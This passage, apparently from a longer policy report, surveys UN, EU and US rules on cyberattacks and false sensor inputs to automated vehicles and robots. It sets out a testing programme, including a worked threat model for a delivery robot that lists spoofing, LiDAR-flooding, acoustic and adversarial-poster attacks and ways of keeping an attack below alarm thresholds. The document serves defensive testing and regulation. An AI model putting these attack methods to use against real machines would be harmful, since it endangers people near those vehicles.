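A 2023 supplement improved the regulation's examples of spoofing, according to *UN R155* (2023), an entry on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The 2026 proposals listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) cover matters such as vehicles built in several stages and separate approval of components. A British proposal concerns companies that operate driverless vehicles, because someone who hacks the operator could send unauthorized requests to its vehicles. None of these proposals focuses on falsified sensor readings.

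### The 2026 rules on automated driving

In June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, including the new UN Regulation No. 185. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, use credible test environments, monitor vehicles after deployment and fit a recorder for safety-relevant data. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* explains that the rules depend more on this kind of evidence than on strict pass/fail tests.

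An automated vehicle must also drive at least as well as a competent human. A competent driver would still stop at a stop sign with a few stickers on it, so a regulator could object to a car that failed to stop without having to decide whether the stickers were a cyberattack.

UN News expected the UN rules for self-driving cars to take effect about a month after adoption, but in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*, the secretary of the working party behind them gave a date of January 2027. The UN forum adopted the rules under two international agreements, and only the older one requires countries to recognize each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong to the newer one. Each of its members decides through its own national process whether to adopt the rules, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), so the UN vote does not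 bind American manufacturers.

### The EU's AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model make mistakes, attacks that few other laws describe so directly.

A 2026 amendment postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as managing electricity supply, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

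*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes many autonomous-driving components as high-risk under the Act. They can be, but most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 15, do not apply directly to vehicles and aircraft that have their own EU approval laws. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. The Commission's separate approval rules for fully automated vehicles date from 2022.

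The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. It excludes medical devices, most road vehicles and certified aviation equipment, which have their own rules, but it can cover home robots, industrial controllers and many small drones. Most of its requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

The Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. When a manufacturer learns that an attacker is exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly enough that a sensor weakness could qualify, but the duty to report applies only once the manufacturer has reliable evidence of an attack.

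### Duties and advice in the United States

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning models gives engineers a common vocabulary, but its use is voluntary. NHTSA's 2022 cybersecurity guidance is also voluntary, although it covers false inputs more explicitly than the UN regulation does. It lists GPS spoofing, altered road signs, interference with LiDAR and radar, and blinded cameras as risks for carmakers to consider.

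In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Australia and several other countries published principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment in places such as power stations. The principles, which create no new legal duties, advise operators to keep people responsible for important decisions and to plan for the AI's failure, and warn against letting language models make safety decisions.

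Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires a company seeking approval for a medical device that can connect to the internet to submit a plan for handling vulnerabilities and a list of the device's software components. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how to comply in non-binding guidance. In 2025 draft guidance on devices with AI, the FDA also asks companies to consider data poisoning and inputs designed to evade a model.

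### What a credible test programme includes

None of these laws prescribes a complete method for testing a machine against false inputs, but the experiments on sensors and models suggest what a good testing programme should include.

*A stated threat model* describes what the attacker knows, can do and can afford, and which outcomes the machine must prevent. Without one, a manufacturer can test its product against only weak attackers and still claim that it is secure.

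*Hardware in the loop* means connecting the machine's real electronics to a simulator that responds to its commands, so that the team can test situations that would be dangerous on a road. But if the simulator sends finished images or point clouds to the computer, it bypasses the sensor's transducer and amplifier, where many attacks act. The team therefore has to aim real light, sound or radio signals at the real sensor in at least some tests.

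A security test should include attackers who know the defence and try to get around it. Otherwise, it may miss an attack that stops transmitting between a sensor's checks, or one that keeps its false readings just below the alarm threshold.

*Whole-system measures* include collisions, needless stops and distance from the intended path. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues cite research in which attacks that fooled a model often did not make the vehicle fail, largely because the attacks' designers had ignored physical properties such as acceleration limits and sensor placement. The team should also run the same tests without an attack, to avoid blaming the attack for ordinary failures.

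*Repeated trials* are needed because a few failures prove little. If an attack fails in all of *n* independent trials, the highest success rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

If an attack fails in all three trials, as it did for most combinations in the test of stickers on commercial cars, its true success rate could still be as high as 63%. Testers need 59 failures in a row to put the limit at 5%, and 299 to put it at 1%. Even then, the result applies only to that attack under the conditions tested.

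### Testing a delivery robot

Suppose a company wants to test a delivery robot that drives on pavements at 1.5 metres per second. The robot has cameras, a LiDAR, a satellite receiver, a motion sensor and a downloaded map.

The threat model assumes one attacker with a few thousand dollars' worth of equipment who has rented an identical robot and studied its defences. The attacker can place objects along the route, aim signals at the robot from up to 10 metres away and submit false reports to the map service, but cannot open the robot's case or run code on it. The robot must not hit anyone, enter the road or block the pavement for more than ten minutes.

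| Attack | Test | Main measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual satellite spoofing | False signals sent by cable to the real receiver, with a simulated street | Distance from the kerb |
| LiDAR flooding | Laser aimed at the moving robot on a closed track with a soft dummy ahead | Smallest distance to the dummy |
| Sound at the motion sensor | Loudspeaker aimed at the complete robot, including its housing | Sideways drift and needless stops |
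| Adversarial poster | Printed pattern beside the track, compared with an ordinary poster | Collisions and needless stops |
| False map report | Test map that shows part of the road as pavement | Whether the robot enters the road |

The satellite test also shows why the attacker needs to know the robot's defences. Suppose the robot drives 60 cm from the kerb, and an attack that stays below its alarm threshold can push it towards the kerb at 20 cm a second. The robot would reach the kerb in three seconds, so if it needs 1.4 seconds to stop, a separate kerb detector has 1.6 seconds to react. A test with a sudden, easily detected jump in position would not show whether the detector can react in that time.

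The company could not rely on approval under the UN vehicle regulations, which apply to vehicles such as cars, lorries and motorcycles. UN expert groups have concluded that delivery robots may need a new category in the future, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In the EU, the Cyber Resilience Act would probably apply to the robot, as would the Machinery Regulation, which from January 2027 requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard.

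### Cataloguing flaws and telling manufacturers

Security teams record flaws in public catalogues. The best known, CVE, gives each known flaw in a product a number. CWE, a related list of general weaknesses, has an entry for recognition systems that handle adversarial inputs badly. MITRE's ATLAS collects methods of attacking AI systems.

A CVE entry works well for a software bug that affects some versions and is fixed in later ones. Sensor flaws are harder to record this way, because one vulnerable motion sensor may be in hundreds of products, and each product's housing and mounting affect how the sensor responds to sound. Model flaws can also change unpredictably, since retraining may make a model resist one adversarial patch without fixing the underlying weakness.

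Manufacturers' responses to researchers have depended partly on whether they could distribute a fix. Google could change its online assistant, but NVIDIA and Analog Devices had already sold the flawed hardware and mainly gave customers advice.

Confidentiality agreements can keep the public from learning which products are affected. The agreement for the tests of stickers on commercial cars probably made the manufacturers more willing to cooperate, but owners of the vulnerable car cannot tell from the study that theirs is affected.

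### Why attacks may go unrecorded

Existing reporting systems could miss an input attack, even one that caused a dangerous manoeuvre. In the United States, companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance to NHTSA. A car that brakes hard for a false obstacle but hits nothing would not normally appear in the crash data. In 2026, NHTSA asked to continue the reporting programme with simpler requirements.

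UN Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to report the results of their monitoring, including new cyberattacks, to an authority at least once a year. It does not require anyone to publish these reports, and manufacturers can report only the attacks they recognize.

The wording of reporting rules can also exclude false inputs. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes proposed guidance for the new rules on automated driving that would change the list of reportable incidents. It would replace "Safety-relevant ECU compromised" with "Any cybersecurity threat identified to safety relevant ECU". An ECU (electronic control unit) is one of a vehicle's built-in computers. A laser that causes false LiDAR readings does not compromise these computers, so the broader wording is more likely to cover it. The proposal would also remove manipulation of the automated system's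 control channel from the list.

After an incident, investigators need the raw sensor data that the perception model received. If a log records only "obstacle ahead, 8 metres", they cannot tell whether the obstacle came from an attacker's laser, a software error or a real object that someone later removed. Keeping the raw data for a short period would help. A LiDAR that produces a million points a second at 16 bytes each generates 480 megabytes in 30 seconds, which a car can easily store. Even the raw points may not be enough to identify the cause, because many LiDARs discard the full waveform, which could contain traces of the attacker's pulses.
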